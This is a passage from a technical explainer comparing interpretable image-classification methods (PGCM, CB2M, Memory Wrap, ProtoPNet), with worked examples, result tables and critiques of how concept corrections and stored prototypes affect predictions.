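The term log p(y | c) rewards correct labels, as in any bottleneck model, and log p(cᵢ | sᵢ) rewards prototypes whose concepts match the annotations. Apart from constants, log p(xᵢ | sᵢ) is the negative squared pixel difference between the part and the prototype's picture, so it favours pictures that represent the data well and a selector that chooses pictures similar to the input. The KL term penalises unequal weights across prototypes, which keeps the selector from settling on a few prototypes too early. CMR handles this problem by resetting its selector.

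Resemblance and correct concepts can conflict. A three and an eight in the same colour may differ in fewer pixels than two threes in different colours, even though the two threes share their concept. PGCM has adjustable weights for the resemblance term and for the term that spreads the selection across prototypes. If the resemblance weight is too low, the selector can learn to choose any prototype with the right concepts, whether or not it looks like the input, and "looks like prototype 1" would no longer describe the choice.

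The table would also mislead if a prototype's embedding contained something that its picture did not show. The selector compares embeddings, whereas people look at pictures. A network called the image decoder produces the picture from the embedding, and nothing forces it to draw everything the embedding holds. PGCM therefore encodes the picture again, with the same encoder that processes the image parts:

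eⱼ′ = encoder(image decoder(eⱼ))

It uses eⱼ′ instead of the original embedding eⱼ during and after training. Anything missing from the picture is also missing from eⱼ′, so it cannot affect the choice of prototype or its concepts.

Generated pictures may be blurred or unrecognizable. Halfway through training, PGCM replaces each prototype with the image part from the training set whose embedding is most similar to it. From then on, the pictures are real image parts and do not change, while the encoder and the network that assigns concepts to prototypes continue to learn.

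Together, these safeguards ensure that the model uses the picture shown in the table and that the picture is recognisable, but not that the encoder takes from it what a person would. For example, the encoder may match other parts to a piece of blond, wavy hair because they are also bright. A whole column can help the reader rule this out, because "blond hair" cannot simply mean "bright" if bright grey hair appears in the table without it. But the comparison is still a calculation with unnamed numbers, and the network that performs it keeps changing after the pictures are fixed.

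It is also unclear how reliably people would spot a misaligned concept. Colamonaco and colleagues print example rows from one training run and find the concepts clearly recognisable. This is easy to accept for a digit or a cyan metal sphere, but the rows for faces include a nose meant to be both big and pointy, which is harder to judge from a small cut-out.

### Accuracy

Colamonaco and colleagues trained PGCM and its competitors on coloured digit sums, faces and birds, three times each. ColorMNIST+ is the digit-sum task with every digit in red, green or blue. For the faces, the labels were "young", "attractive" and "male", and the researchers chose concepts visible in one of the four parts. Concept accuracy is again balanced accuracy.

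| Model | Digits, concepts | Digits, sum | Faces, concepts | Faces, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 99.2 | 99.6 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Concept Residual Model | 99.0 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 84.8 |
| CMR | 99.0 | 99.2 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| PGCM | 99.2 | 99.7 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Network without concepts | – | 99.2 | – | 84.7 |

Digit accuracy does not distinguish the models, since even the network without concepts solves the task. But PGCM loses no accuracy by predicting digits from a limited set of pictures.

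On faces, PGCM did slightly worse than the bottleneck model, even though the comparison somewhat favoured PGCM, which used outlines of the hair, skin, lips and nose that came with the data set. Colamonaco and colleagues consider the extra effort of making such outlines comparable to that of annotating concepts. A ready-made segmentation network can supply the outlines when the data set does not.

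For the birds, Colamonaco and colleagues' conference slides give the bottleneck model 89.9% for concepts and 63.6% for species, and PGCM 90.7% and 63.4%. The slides do not include CMR in this comparison. The figures show less about pictures as evidence than they seem to, because the researchers gave all the models embeddings instead of photographs. The embeddings came from a separate network first trained on the species and the concepts, either to keep training manageable or perhaps because birds are hard to learn from pixels. PGCM's prototypes for birds are therefore embeddings, and its resemblance term compares these instead of pixels. A user could still look up the photograph behind a prototype, but the embedding may reflect any part of it, including the branch the bird is sitting on.

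Colamonaco and colleagues also trained PGCM on CLEVR-Hans, whose images each show several toy objects. They did not run the other models on it, because those models would need an extra procedure to match their predictions to the right objects. PGCM avoids this by separating the objects first. It performed almost perfectly, and they expect the other models would too with such a procedure.

### Repairing a row

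A user can correct a wrong row in the table. Colamonaco and colleagues give the example of a picture of a big blue rubber cylinder that the model has stored as a sphere. The user can delete the prototype or change "sphere" to "cylinder". Users can also add a picture, and the trained networks then compute its embedding and concept values.

Deleting a row or changing its concepts affects all later predictions that use the row, whereas an ordinary concept intervention corrects a single input. Deleting a row shifts its weight to the remaining prototypes, which works well only if one of them fits the same inputs. Changing the row's concepts keeps its picture available. Neither change helps if the picture and its concepts agree but the selector chooses the row for the wrong inputs.

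To test these repairs, Colamonaco and colleagues trained PGCM on data with some wrong annotations. In the training and validation data, each three had a 30% chance of being annotated as a one, and each four a 30% chance of being annotated as an eight. If all digits are equally common, about 6% of the digits had a wrong annotation. The test data had correct annotations. After training, some of the prototypes combined a picture of one digit with the concept for another.

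| Repair | Concept accuracy before | Concept accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting wrong prototypes | 92.9 ± 0.3 | 96.9 ± 0.9 |
| Correcting their concepts | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 1.4 |

Training on correct annotations gave 99.2%, so correcting the concepts recovered about five of the 6.4 points lost to the errors. The results of the two repairs overlap too much to say which is better.

This is stronger evidence for the table than the example rows are, because changing its readable contents changed the predictions as intended. An ordinary bottleneck model doesn't allow a comparable edit, because its faulty representation of a three is spread across the encoder's parameters. However, the repair was easy for a person to make, since anyone can see that a picture of a three is not a one. The grey hair example in Colamonaco and colleagues' summary for general readers, in which a model might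 be relying on background texture, would be harder to repair if the picture showed both grey hair and that texture.

### One correction, several concepts

PGCM's concepts come from shared prototypes, so Colamonaco and colleagues use a correction to one concept to update the others. If a person says that a concept is true, the model excludes every prototype for which that concept is false and recomputes all the concepts from the rest.

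With digits, this can correct all the concepts at once. Suppose the model mistakes a four for a nine and the user sets "four" to true. Only prototypes of fours remain, so "nine" becomes false without a second correction. The user can also assign a part to a prototype or rule a prototype out. H-CMR also spreads corrections, but it uses rules between concepts, whereas PGCM relies on which concepts occur together in its stored examples.

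In the experiments, the researchers corrected concepts in a random order that was the same for all inputs. During training, they also replaced one in five concept predictions with the true value, which makes models more responsive to corrections. Spreading the corrections raised label accuracy substantially more than any other method on the digits and especially on the birds. Bird attributes are strongly correlated, so correcting one attribute often led to prototypes that were right about others. CMR and the Concept Residual Model responded much less because of their sidechannels.

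On faces, concept accuracy improved more when PGCM corrected each concept separately than when corrections were spread. With spreading, label accuracy was sometimes slightly lower than with the other methods. Colamonaco and colleagues attribute this to the weak dependencies between facial attributes. For example, knowing that someone's hair is blond barely helps predict whether it is wavy.

The red cube from the earlier table shows how a correct intervention can do harm. The model predicted "red" and "not a cube". If a person sets "cube" to true, the only remaining prototype is the blue cube, so "red" changes from true to false. One value is still wrong, whereas changing only "cube" would have made both right. If the person then sets "red" to true, no prototype has both concepts, and the procedure, taken literally, has nothing left from which to compute a prediction.

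### The cost of more prototypes

Storing more examples would solve the red cube problem. When Colamonaco and colleagues used more prototypes on CLEVR-Hans, concept accuracy rose, followed by label accuracy. They used 30 prototypes for the digits, 100 for the toy objects, 120 for the faces and 350 for the birds.

The first two numbers are close to the number needed to store every combination. Ten digits in three colours make 30 different pictures. The toy objects come in three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials, which makes 96 combinations, or 97 with the empty image. An ordinary encoder can learn "red" and "cube" separately and describe a red cube it has never seen. A prototype supplies all its concepts at once, so PGCM needs either a stored example of the combination or a suitable mixture of others.

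Faces have far more combinations of properties than the table has rows. Dividing the 120 prototypes equally among the four parts would give 30 for hair, but just five independent yes-or-no properties of hair give 32 combinations. This may be why concept accuracy fell for faces and not for digits or birds, although the bird model is hard to compare because it worked with embeddings.

Every added row makes the table slower to check. A definition such as "looks like prototype 1 or looks like prototype 2" is easy to understand, but a common concept may be active in dozens of the 120 rows for faces. Colamonaco and colleagues describe this as a basic trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which PGCM shares with other prototype-based models. The computation for each prediction also grows in proportion to the number of prototypes, because the model compares every image part with every prototype.

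## A memory of past mistakes and their corrections

CMR and PGCM fill their memories during training. The Concept Bottleneck Memory Model (CB2M), which Steinmann and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, starts with a trained bottleneck model and stores only inputs that model gets wrong. Each entry is a real case with a correction provided by a person.

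CB2M stores each concept intervention and reapplies it to similar photographs. It leaves the concept encoder and the task predictor unchanged, so the memory can extend any bottleneck model that gives access to its encodings and accepts interventions.

### Writing and reading an entry

Each memory entry stores an encoding of the input, taken from just before the last layer of the concept encoder. It also stores the intervention, which lists only the concepts that a person set and their values.

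For a new input, CB2M goes through these steps:

1. The encoder computes the encoding of the new input.
2. CB2M measures the Euclidean distance from this encoding to every stored one. This is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.
3. If the nearest stored mistake lies within a threshold, CB2M overwrites the predicted concepts with the values in that entry.
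4. The task predictor computes the label from the resulting list. If no mistake is close enough, it uses the encoder's own predictions.

Suppose the memory holds two mistakes and the threshold is 1.0. For a new photograph of a bird, the encoder predicts a yellow bill but neither black wings nor a white belly.

| Entry | Distance | Stored correction | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | "Black wings" true, "yellow bill" false | Yes |
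| B | 2.1 | "White belly" true | No |

Entry A changes two values, so the task predictor receives "black wings, no yellow bill, no white belly". Raising the threshold to 2.5 would not change this, because CB2M reuses only the nearest correction. Without entry A, the photograph would get no correction at a threshold of 1.0 and the correction from B at 2.5.

This way of choosing an entry is easier to follow than a neural selector. CB2M does not take a weighted average of entries, so the entry it displays is the one that changed the concepts, and a user can see which values it changed. The distance is harder to interpret because it is computed from unnamed numbers. To judge whether two birds are alike, a user also needs the original photograph, which must be stored with its encoding.

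The encoding limits what the memory can do. The encoder's last layer computes the concept predictions from the encoding, so two inputs with nearly the same encoding get nearly the same predictions, even if their true concepts differ. For example, the encoder might mistake a white gull in deep shade for a bird with black wings and give a crow almost the same encoding. The stored correction for the gull would then remove "black wings" from the crow, where the prediction was right. Reusing a correction therefore helps only if most inputs near a stored mistake share that mistake.

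### Setting the threshold

Steinmann and colleagues call a correction valid for an input if it does not turn a correct label into a wrong one. Ideally, any correction that is valid for one input would also be valid for every other input within the threshold. They replace this strict condition with a search for the largest threshold at which accuracy on the whole data set is at least as high with the memory as without it.

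To find the threshold, they fill the memory with the model's mistakes on validation data, which are examples set aside for such choices, and use the recorded annotations to simulate a person's corrections. They then try different thresholds on the training data. This search takes little compute because it doesn't require training a network.

Taken literally, the rule can choose a poor threshold. If a threshold of 3 repairs 40 labels and spoils 5, while a threshold of 5 repairs 60 and spoils 60, both satisfy the condition and the rule picks 5, which gives no net gain in correct labels. Using training images to choose the threshold probably prevents this in practice. A trained model already labels most of those images correctly, so reused corrections can spoil many more labels than they can repair, which favours a small threshold.

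The error rates fit this explanation. In the bird experiment, CB2M applied a stored correction to only 0.8% of the photographs without a mistake, but it applied none to 87% of the mistakes. Steinmann and colleagues prefer missed mistakes to unnecessary corrections because they want the output to be reliable when CB2M does intervene.

### Reuse on altered birds and rare digits

The two main tests of reuse differ in how the stored mistakes relate to the test images.

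On the CUB bird dataset, Steinmann and colleagues first collected the model's mistakes on the original test photographs and stored simulated corrections for them. They then altered the same photographs by changing the colours, blurring them, blacking out areas or adding one of two kinds of noise, and tested CB2M on the results.

In the digit task, the model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, with the ten digits as its concepts. The training data contained only 5% of the usual number of nines, so the encoder learned them badly. The validation data had the normal share of nines, and the memory stored the mistakes the model made on it.

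The table shows accuracy in per cent. The rows for corrected images cover only the images to which CB2M applied a stored correction.

| Test images | Concepts, without memory | Concepts, with memory | Labels, without memory | Labels, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birds, corrected images | 86.4 | 99.0 | 5.0 | 88.7 |
| Altered birds, all images | 94.7 | 98.7 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Rare nines, corrected images | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.5 | 93.7 |
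| Rare nines, all images | 97.5 | 98.0 | 91.2 | 94.0 |

The reported overall concept accuracy of 98.7% seems to be wrong. CB2M corrected an average of 289 altered bird images, about 5% of the test set. Raising the concept accuracy on those images from 86.4% to 99.0% adds about 0.6 points overall, which gives 95.3%. The same calculation for label accuracy gives 69.0%, very close to the reported figure.

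The increase from 5.0% to 88.7% comes mostly from correcting altered copies of photographs whose corrections were already in the memory. It shows that CB2M can recognise a photograph after a change of colour or some blurring, which would be useful for a camera that sees the same scene in different light. It gives little evidence on whether a correction for one crow helps with another. Adding either kind of noise disrupted even this recognition of copies, and far fewer of the noisy images received a correction.

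The annotations make the bird test even easier. All crows in this data set have the same concept values after the majority vote, so a complete correction for one crow is the concept list of its species. In effect, CB2M then just returns the species of the most similar stored bird.

The digits are better evidence for reuse, because the stored mistakes and the test images are different pictures. The model makes the same kind of error on many unfamiliar nines, and a correction for one nine also works for others. But even here, 22.5% of the corrected digits already had the right label before CB2M intervened, so those corrections were unnecessary.

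When Steinmann and colleagues made each of the other nine digits rare in turn, CB2M raised accuracy from 92.9% to 95.0% on average. With the full set of digits, it did not improve accuracy. The model already labelled 97.7% of the images correctly, and its few mistakes were so unlike one another that CB2M found no image close enough to reuse a correction.

The effect of memory size also differs between the two tests. Steinmann and colleagues repeated both with 25%, 50% and 75% of the stored corrections. In the bird test, the improvement grew roughly in proportion to memory size, as expected if each entry mainly helps with copies of its own photograph. In the digit test, a quarter of the corrections was enough for an improvement.

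A larger memory also covers more of the encoding space, so a new input is more likely to lie near a stored mistake that does not apply to it. Accuracy on the corrected images fell somewhat as the memory grew, but stayed far above that of the model without a memory.

### Detecting a mistake before anyone corrects it

CB2M can also use its memory to signal when human help is needed. For this, an entry needs only the encoding of a mistake. CB2M gives a warning if at least k stored mistakes lie within the threshold distance of the new input. In the example with distances of 0.8 and 2.1 and a threshold of 1.0, only one mistake is close enough, so CB2M warns if k is 1 but not if k is 2.

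The memory for detection leaves out wrong labels that came from the task predictor, because correcting concepts would not help with those. It stores a mistake only if concept accuracy on that input was below a further threshold. In most of the bird runs this threshold was 0.99, so at least two of the 112 concepts had to be wrong.

The distance threshold was 10 or 11 for detection on ordinary CUB and 3.5 for reuse on the altered birds, and k was between 2 and 4. A looser threshold makes sense for detection because a false alarm only wastes a person's time, whereas a wrongly reused correction can change the label without anyone noticing.

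Steinmann and colleagues compared CB2M with a standard method that uses no memory and treats a low probability for the most likely class as a sign of a mistake. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 50.

| Data | Class probability | CB2M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CUB | 83.7 ± 1.1 | 84.8 ± 0.7 |
| Digits with rare nines | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 88.7 ± 0.4 |
| Digits, full set | 93.3 ± 0.2 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |

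CB2M was about as good as the simpler method on ordinary photographs and much worse on isolated mistakes. It was clearly better only on confounded data. Steinmann and colleagues also combined the two methods, and the combination did about as well as the better one on each data set they tried it on.

CB2M did slightly better than the class probability at finding mistakes that a person can repair. Simulated corrections of the bird images it flagged achieved 75.5% of the improvement that correct concepts could bring, against 70.1% for the class probability and 34.3% for a random choice of images. The bird concepts form 28 groups, such as all the possible beak colours. Correcting ten well-chosen groups gave about 60% of the maximum improvement, and correcting more than nineteen hardly helped further.

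### Editing the memory or retraining the network

The obvious alternative to storing corrections is fine-tuning, which means training the existing network a little further on the corrected examples. Steinmann and colleagues did this too, and the result depended on the data:

| Model | Altered birds, labels | Rare nines, labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 64.8 | 91.2 |
| CB2M | 69.1 | 94.0 |
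| Fine-tuned, one pass through the data | 67.4 | 91.8 |
| Fine-tuned, ten passes (birds) or five (digits) | 74.7 | 91.8 |

Longer fine-tuning was clearly more accurate than CB2M on the bird images. A memory that changes 5% of the predictions can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points, whereas fine-tuning changes the encoder for every image. To match that accuracy, CB2M would have to recognise more of the mistakes.

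The main text and an appendix conflict on which data was used to fine-tune the network in this comparison. According to the main text, it was the data from which the stored corrections came, which for the birds would be the unaltered test photographs. According to the appendix, it was the validation set. If the appendix is right, fine-tuning outperformed CB2M even though the network had not been trained on the tested photographs in any form, while CB2M had stored corrections for them.

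The main argument for the memory is therefore that corrections are easy to add and remove. A new correction takes effect immediately and requires no training, which matters if the network is large and corrections keep arriving. Deleting an entry removes its effect completely, because the underlying network has not changed. Fine-tuning spreads the influence of a bad correction across the parameters, which makes it hard to remove.

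Searching a larger memory takes longer, but Steinmann and colleagues don't expect this to be a serious obstacle. Fast approximate searches can handle millions of entries, and people are unlikely to supply that many corrections. Readability seems to be a more serious problem, because a person cannot review thousands of entries one by one. Steinmann and colleagues suggest merging similar mistakes into prototypes, which would make CB2M more like PGCM.

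A memory also repeats any errors stored in it. All the stored corrections in these experiments came from the annotations, so they were correct by construction. *Measuring What Matters* gives an idea of how much accuracy depends on correct answers. Its bottleneck model classifies robots, and a person or program may correct concepts the model is uncertain about. The model's accuracy was 84.5% without corrections. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised it to 91.8% with perfect answers and to 88.6% with answers from simulated experts, but lowered it to 83.9% with answers from a language model. When the simulated experts corrected all the uncertain concepts, accuracy was only 86.0%, so their additional answers lowered it overall.

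A malicious user could store false corrections on purpose, which would then affect every sufficiently similar input. The damage may be greatest in models whose labels depend heavily on the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares models on the bird photographs and finds that the more a model's labels depend on the concepts, the more it gains from correct values and loses from incorrect ones. Steinmann and colleagues point out that people can at least inspect the memory for false entries. Reviewers can spot values that visibly contradict the photograph, but without expert knowledge they might not notice a wrong value for a medical concept.

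### When a correct correction makes the prediction worse

Even a true concept value can make a prediction worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average loss on the label after the correction and R(∅) the average loss without any. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it also rises when the model gives the right label a lower probability. A positive η therefore means worse predictions on average, but not necessarily more wrong labels.

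Verghese and colleagues studied hybrid models similar to the Concept Residual Model, whose task predictor also receives a list of unnamed numbers that a person cannot correct. In their proof that this can go badly wrong, the label is

label = concept + b × hidden property

where the concept and the hidden property are each 0 or 1, and nobody has annotated the hidden property. The model has one unnamed number, which is 0 if the predicted concept equals the hidden property and 1 if it differs. Take b = 10, and an input whose true concept is 1 and whose hidden property is 0, so that the label is 1. The encoder wrongly predicts 0 for the concept.

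| | Concept value | Unnamed number | Hidden property, as inferred | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Correcting the concept value increases the prediction error from 1 to 10, because the unnamed number still refers to the old, wrong value and the task predictor now decodes it incorrectly. A larger b can make this increase arbitrarily large.

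The researchers then measured harm on CUB, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained to predict well when all 50 concepts are correct, completing the corrections reduced the loss, but 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one state in which the loss was higher than without any correction. Adding a penalty for each individual correction that increases the loss lowered this to 51.4%.

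These percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they include even tiny increases. The worst increase along the sampled orders averaged 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it. Harm was also greater when the concepts left out more of what the task needs.

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and also found less harm with the penalty in all 80 concept sets. But the loss was higher in all 80, before, during and after the corrections. Harm is measured from the uncorrected prediction, so a model can reduce it by making that prediction worse. It can also reduce harm by responding less to every correction, including useful ones. When two models started from the same predictions on one collection of breast ultrasound images, training for the worst possible correction instead of the average one cut the harm by 0.039 but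 the benefit by 0.073. The ultrasound models predicted their concepts poorly, so better encoders might change the balance between harm and benefit.

CB2M's experiments used plain bottleneck models, without a separate list of unnamed numbers, so the figures for hybrid models do not carry over directly. But Verghese and colleagues argue that a partial correction can cause problems even when the concepts are complete, because correcting one concept and leaving a related one wrong may produce a combination that was absent from the task predictor's training data. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports such a problem in jointly trained bottleneck models with soft concepts. Their accuracy dipped partway through a series of corrections, which the paper attributes to leakage.

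Reusing corrections makes unusual combinations of concept values more likely. When a person corrects two concepts on one photograph and CB2M copies the corrections to another, the second photograph's concept values mix those checked on the first with unchecked predictions. If the original correction increased the loss, CB2M may increase it again for every nearby input. Checking every concept avoids this mixture, but few people will check all 112 concepts for a bird.

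The threshold rule does not prevent this, because it is based only on total accuracy, where repaired labels can hide spoiled ones. Choosing the threshold that causes the least harm would not work either, since a threshold of zero practically switches the memory off, which removes both harm and benefit. A more informative test would use the short, partial corrections that people actually make and count repaired and spoiled labels separately at each threshold, much as Lai and colleagues separate harm from benefit.

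A similar problem occurs in memories for language agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with a language model. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tests memory systems on tasks that resemble a stored task but no longer meet the condition for applying its correction. An existing memory system made the outcome worse in 27.6% of these cases, and the paper's own system did so in 11.8%.

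## How explanations by training examples and image prototypes differ

CMR, PGCM and CB2M all need people to name concepts and annotate the training data with them. Other methods explain a label with pictures alone. The simplest leaves the classifier unchanged and shows the user the training photographs closest to the input. Poché and colleagues point out that the result depends on the space in which the method measures distance. Distances between raw pixels describe the data more than the classifier, so newer methods compare embeddings from inside the network. The classifier still does not use the displayed photographs to compute the label, whereas Memory Wrap and ProtoPNet use their stored pictures in that computation.

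### Predicting with a few training photographs

La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021), in *Memory Wrap*, replace the last layer of an ordinary image classifier with a memory of training photographs. One prediction takes five steps:

1. The program draws 100 photographs at random from the training data, which gives about ten for each of the ten classes in their experiments.
2. The remaining layers of the classifier turn the input and the 100 photographs into embeddings.
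3. The model computes the cosine similarity between the input's embedding and each of the others. This is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
4. A function called sparsemax converts the similarities into weights, many of which are exactly zero.
5. The model adds up the photographs' embeddings according to their weights. A small neural network then computes the label from this sum and the input's own embedding.

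Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

wⱼ = max(sⱼ − τ, 0)

The value of τ is whatever makes the weights add up to one. For the three scores in this example, it is 0.25.

| Photograph | Similarity | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.457 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.338 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.205 | 0 |

Softmax gives C a fifth of the weight, although C barely resembles the input. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so all 100 photographs would contribute to every prediction. Sparsemax gives C a weight of zero, so a user who sees A and B has seen every photograph that contributed.

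Like softmax, sparsemax depends only on the differences between scores. If the similarities were 0.3, 0.0 and −0.5, each 0.6 lower than before, the weights would stay the same, so the user can't tell from a weight of 0.65 whether photograph A is a close match.

The last network also receives the input's embedding, so the photographs alone do not determine the label. La Rosa and colleagues tested a variant without this direct path. With 5,000 training images of house numbers and a compact classifier called MobileNet-v2, the variant was about as accurate as the full model (88.8% against 88.7%), while the classifier without a memory reached 85.5%. With only 1,000 training images, the full model reached 66.9%, the variant 60.6% and the classifier without a memory 42.7%. The memory helps most when data are scarce, and its advantage mostly disappears with the full training data.

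Removing the direct path would make the photographs a more complete explanation and, for some data sets, reduce accuracy only slightly. But a neural network would still compute the label from a mixture of unnamed numbers, so nobody could work out the label from the displayed photographs. A linear last layer would make each photograph's contribution easier to see. La Rosa and colleagues considered a linear layer but chose a neural network because it trained more reliably with their standard settings.

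Because the program draws a new memory at random for each batch of inputs, the same photograph can get a different explanation, and possibly a different label, in another batch. La Rosa and colleagues ran each test five times and averaged the accuracy to reduce this effect. The random draw also means that nobody can review the memory in advance without reading the whole training set.

### Examples and counterfactuals

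La Rosa and colleagues sort the photographs with positive weight by the class that the network predicts for them. A photograph is an explanation by example if its predicted class matches the input's. Otherwise it is a counterfactual, a similar image that the network classifies differently. The photograph's true label doesn't matter, so a photograph of a cat that the network mistakes for a dog is an explanation by example when the network predicts "dog" for the input.

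Poché and colleagues define a counterfactual drawn from the training data as the closest training example with a different prediction:

CF(x) = the x′ that minimises dist(x, x′) among all training examples with h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Here h is the classifier. By this definition, an input has a counterfactual whenever the classifier predicts more than one class in the training data. In Memory Wrap, a counterfactual must be among the 100 photographs drawn and must receive a positive weight, so some inputs have none. La Rosa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is sure of its prediction. It could also mean that the draw included no similar photograph from another class.

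The retrieved photographs can show what the network relies on. Two house-number images were almost the same, but one was shifted sideways so that a different digit was in the centre. The memory returned fives and threes for one image and mostly ones for the other. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the network probably used the shape of the central digit and ignored the colours and surroundings. In another case, the top photographs had similar colours but different shapes, which suggests that the network had wrongly relied on colour. In both cases, a person had to infer the common feature from several pictures.

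A counterfactual at the top of the ranking is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. The table gives results for Memory Wrap with MobileNet-v2 and 5,000 training images. CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 are collections of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Data | Inputs with a counterfactual at the top (%) | Accuracy on these inputs (%) | Accuracy on all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 5.4 | 49.0 | 88.7 |
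| CIFAR-10 | 11.5 | 45.8 | 75.3 |
| CINIC-10 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 52.2 |

La Rosa and colleagues suggest warning users that a prediction may be unreliable when the top photograph is a counterfactual, but this warning would miss most mistakes. On house numbers, 11.3% of inputs get a wrong label, and about 2.8% get a wrong label and have a counterfactual at the top. The warning would therefore catch about a quarter of the mistakes, and about half of all warnings would be false alarms. It would catch about a quarter of the mistakes on CIFAR-10 and about a third on CINIC-10. For the remaining mistakes, the top photograph has the same predicted class as the input, so it appears to support the wrong label.

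### Scoring a bird by its parts

A whole photograph contains many features that might explain a match. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; presented at NeurIPS in 2019) narrows the comparison to parts of the image. Its model, ProtoPNet, is a part-prototype network, which scores classes by how closely image regions match learned prototypes of parts.

For birds, ProtoPNet turns a photograph into a grid of seven by seven patches, each with its own embedding. Every prototype is an embedding of the same length. There are ten prototypes for each species, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB. The similarity between a photograph and prototype p is

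g = max over patches z of log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared Euclidean distance and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, for illustration, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a perfect match gives 9.21. Only the best-matching of the 49 patches counts, so a bird's head can match a head prototype wherever it appears in the photograph.

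ProtoPNet then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. Chen and colleagues show the calculation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The table gives the three prototypes displayed for the correct species and for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

| Species | Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | 1 (head) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
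| Red-bellied | 2 (wing) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | 3 | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-bellied | Total, including those not displayed | | | 32.736 |
| Red-cockaded | 1 | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | 2 | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | 3 | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| Red-cockaded | Total, including those not displayed | | | 16.886 |

Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the three displayed prototypes supply only 16.929 of the 32.736 points for the red-bellied woodpecker, or about half. A full explanation of the label would list all the prototypes for this species and show that none of the other 199 species scored higher.

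ProtoPNet needs only species labels for training. One term in its objective pulls at least one patch of each photograph close to a prototype of its own species, and another pushes the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to a real piece of a photograph. PGCM includes a similar step for the same reason. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier prototype network, which used a decoder to draw its prototypes, failed to produce realistic pictures of natural scenes.

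Replacing the prototypes could change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correctly classified photograph keeps its label if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the gap must be about 14 to 16 points, so the theorem applies only to very confident predictions. The woodpecker photograph, with a gap of 15.85, would be a borderline case.

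The last stage of training pushes the weights between a species and the prototypes of other species towards zero, so that a species gains few points from the bird's lack of resemblance to another species.

To show which part of a photograph matches a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 5% of pixels, or about 2,500 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph. Because this share is fixed, the size of the box is a poor guide to how much of the photograph affected the match. A patch embedding can also contain information from outside the box, because each layer of the network combines neighbouring regions. PGCM instead blacks out the rest of the photograph before it computes the embedding.

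On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six networks. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. Chen and colleagues say the combined model keeps the same interpretable form, but a user would have to examine 6,000 prototypes instead of 2,000.

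A single patch can also be ambiguous. A piece of blue wing might stand for the colour, the feather pattern or the wing's shape. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore shows several training patches for each prototype. If the patches share only their shade of blue, the colour is probably what matters. The method's accuracy was comparable to that of existing prototype networks. A column of PGCM's concept alignment table helps the reader in the same way and also names the shared feature.

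### Five explanations of one photograph

A photograph shows a Laysan albatross, a seabird with a white body and dark wings, standing in grass. The five models might explain the label as follows. The CMR rule comes from Debot and colleagues' rulebook, and the other details are invented.

- Memory Wrap: "This is a Laysan albatross. The most similar photograph in the memory shows another Laysan albatross (weight 0.65). The counterfactual is a photograph of a black-footed albatross (weight 0.35)."
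- ProtoPNet: "This is a Laysan albatross. Its head looks like the head in this training photograph (5.5 points), and its wing looks like the wing in that one (4.0 points). The species has 30 points in total, and the next best has 18."
- CMR: "This is a Laysan albatross. The selected rule requires a white throat, a white breast, a white belly and a black eye, among other things, and the predicted concepts satisfy it. Grey wings are irrelevant."
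- PGCM: "The head looks like this stored head, which has the concepts 'white throat' and 'black eye'. The body looks like this stored body, which has 'white breast' and 'white belly'. From these concepts, the task predictor computed 'Laysan albatross'."
- CB2M: "The concept encoder predicted a grey belly. This photograph is close to a stored mistake for which a person corrected the belly to white. With the same correction, the label is 'Laysan albatross'."

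CB2M gives this kind of explanation only when a stored mistake is close enough. For most photographs, it would show only the concept predictions of the underlying bottleneck model. The PGCM explanation would come from a version of the model that compares image parts, as it did for faces but not for birds.

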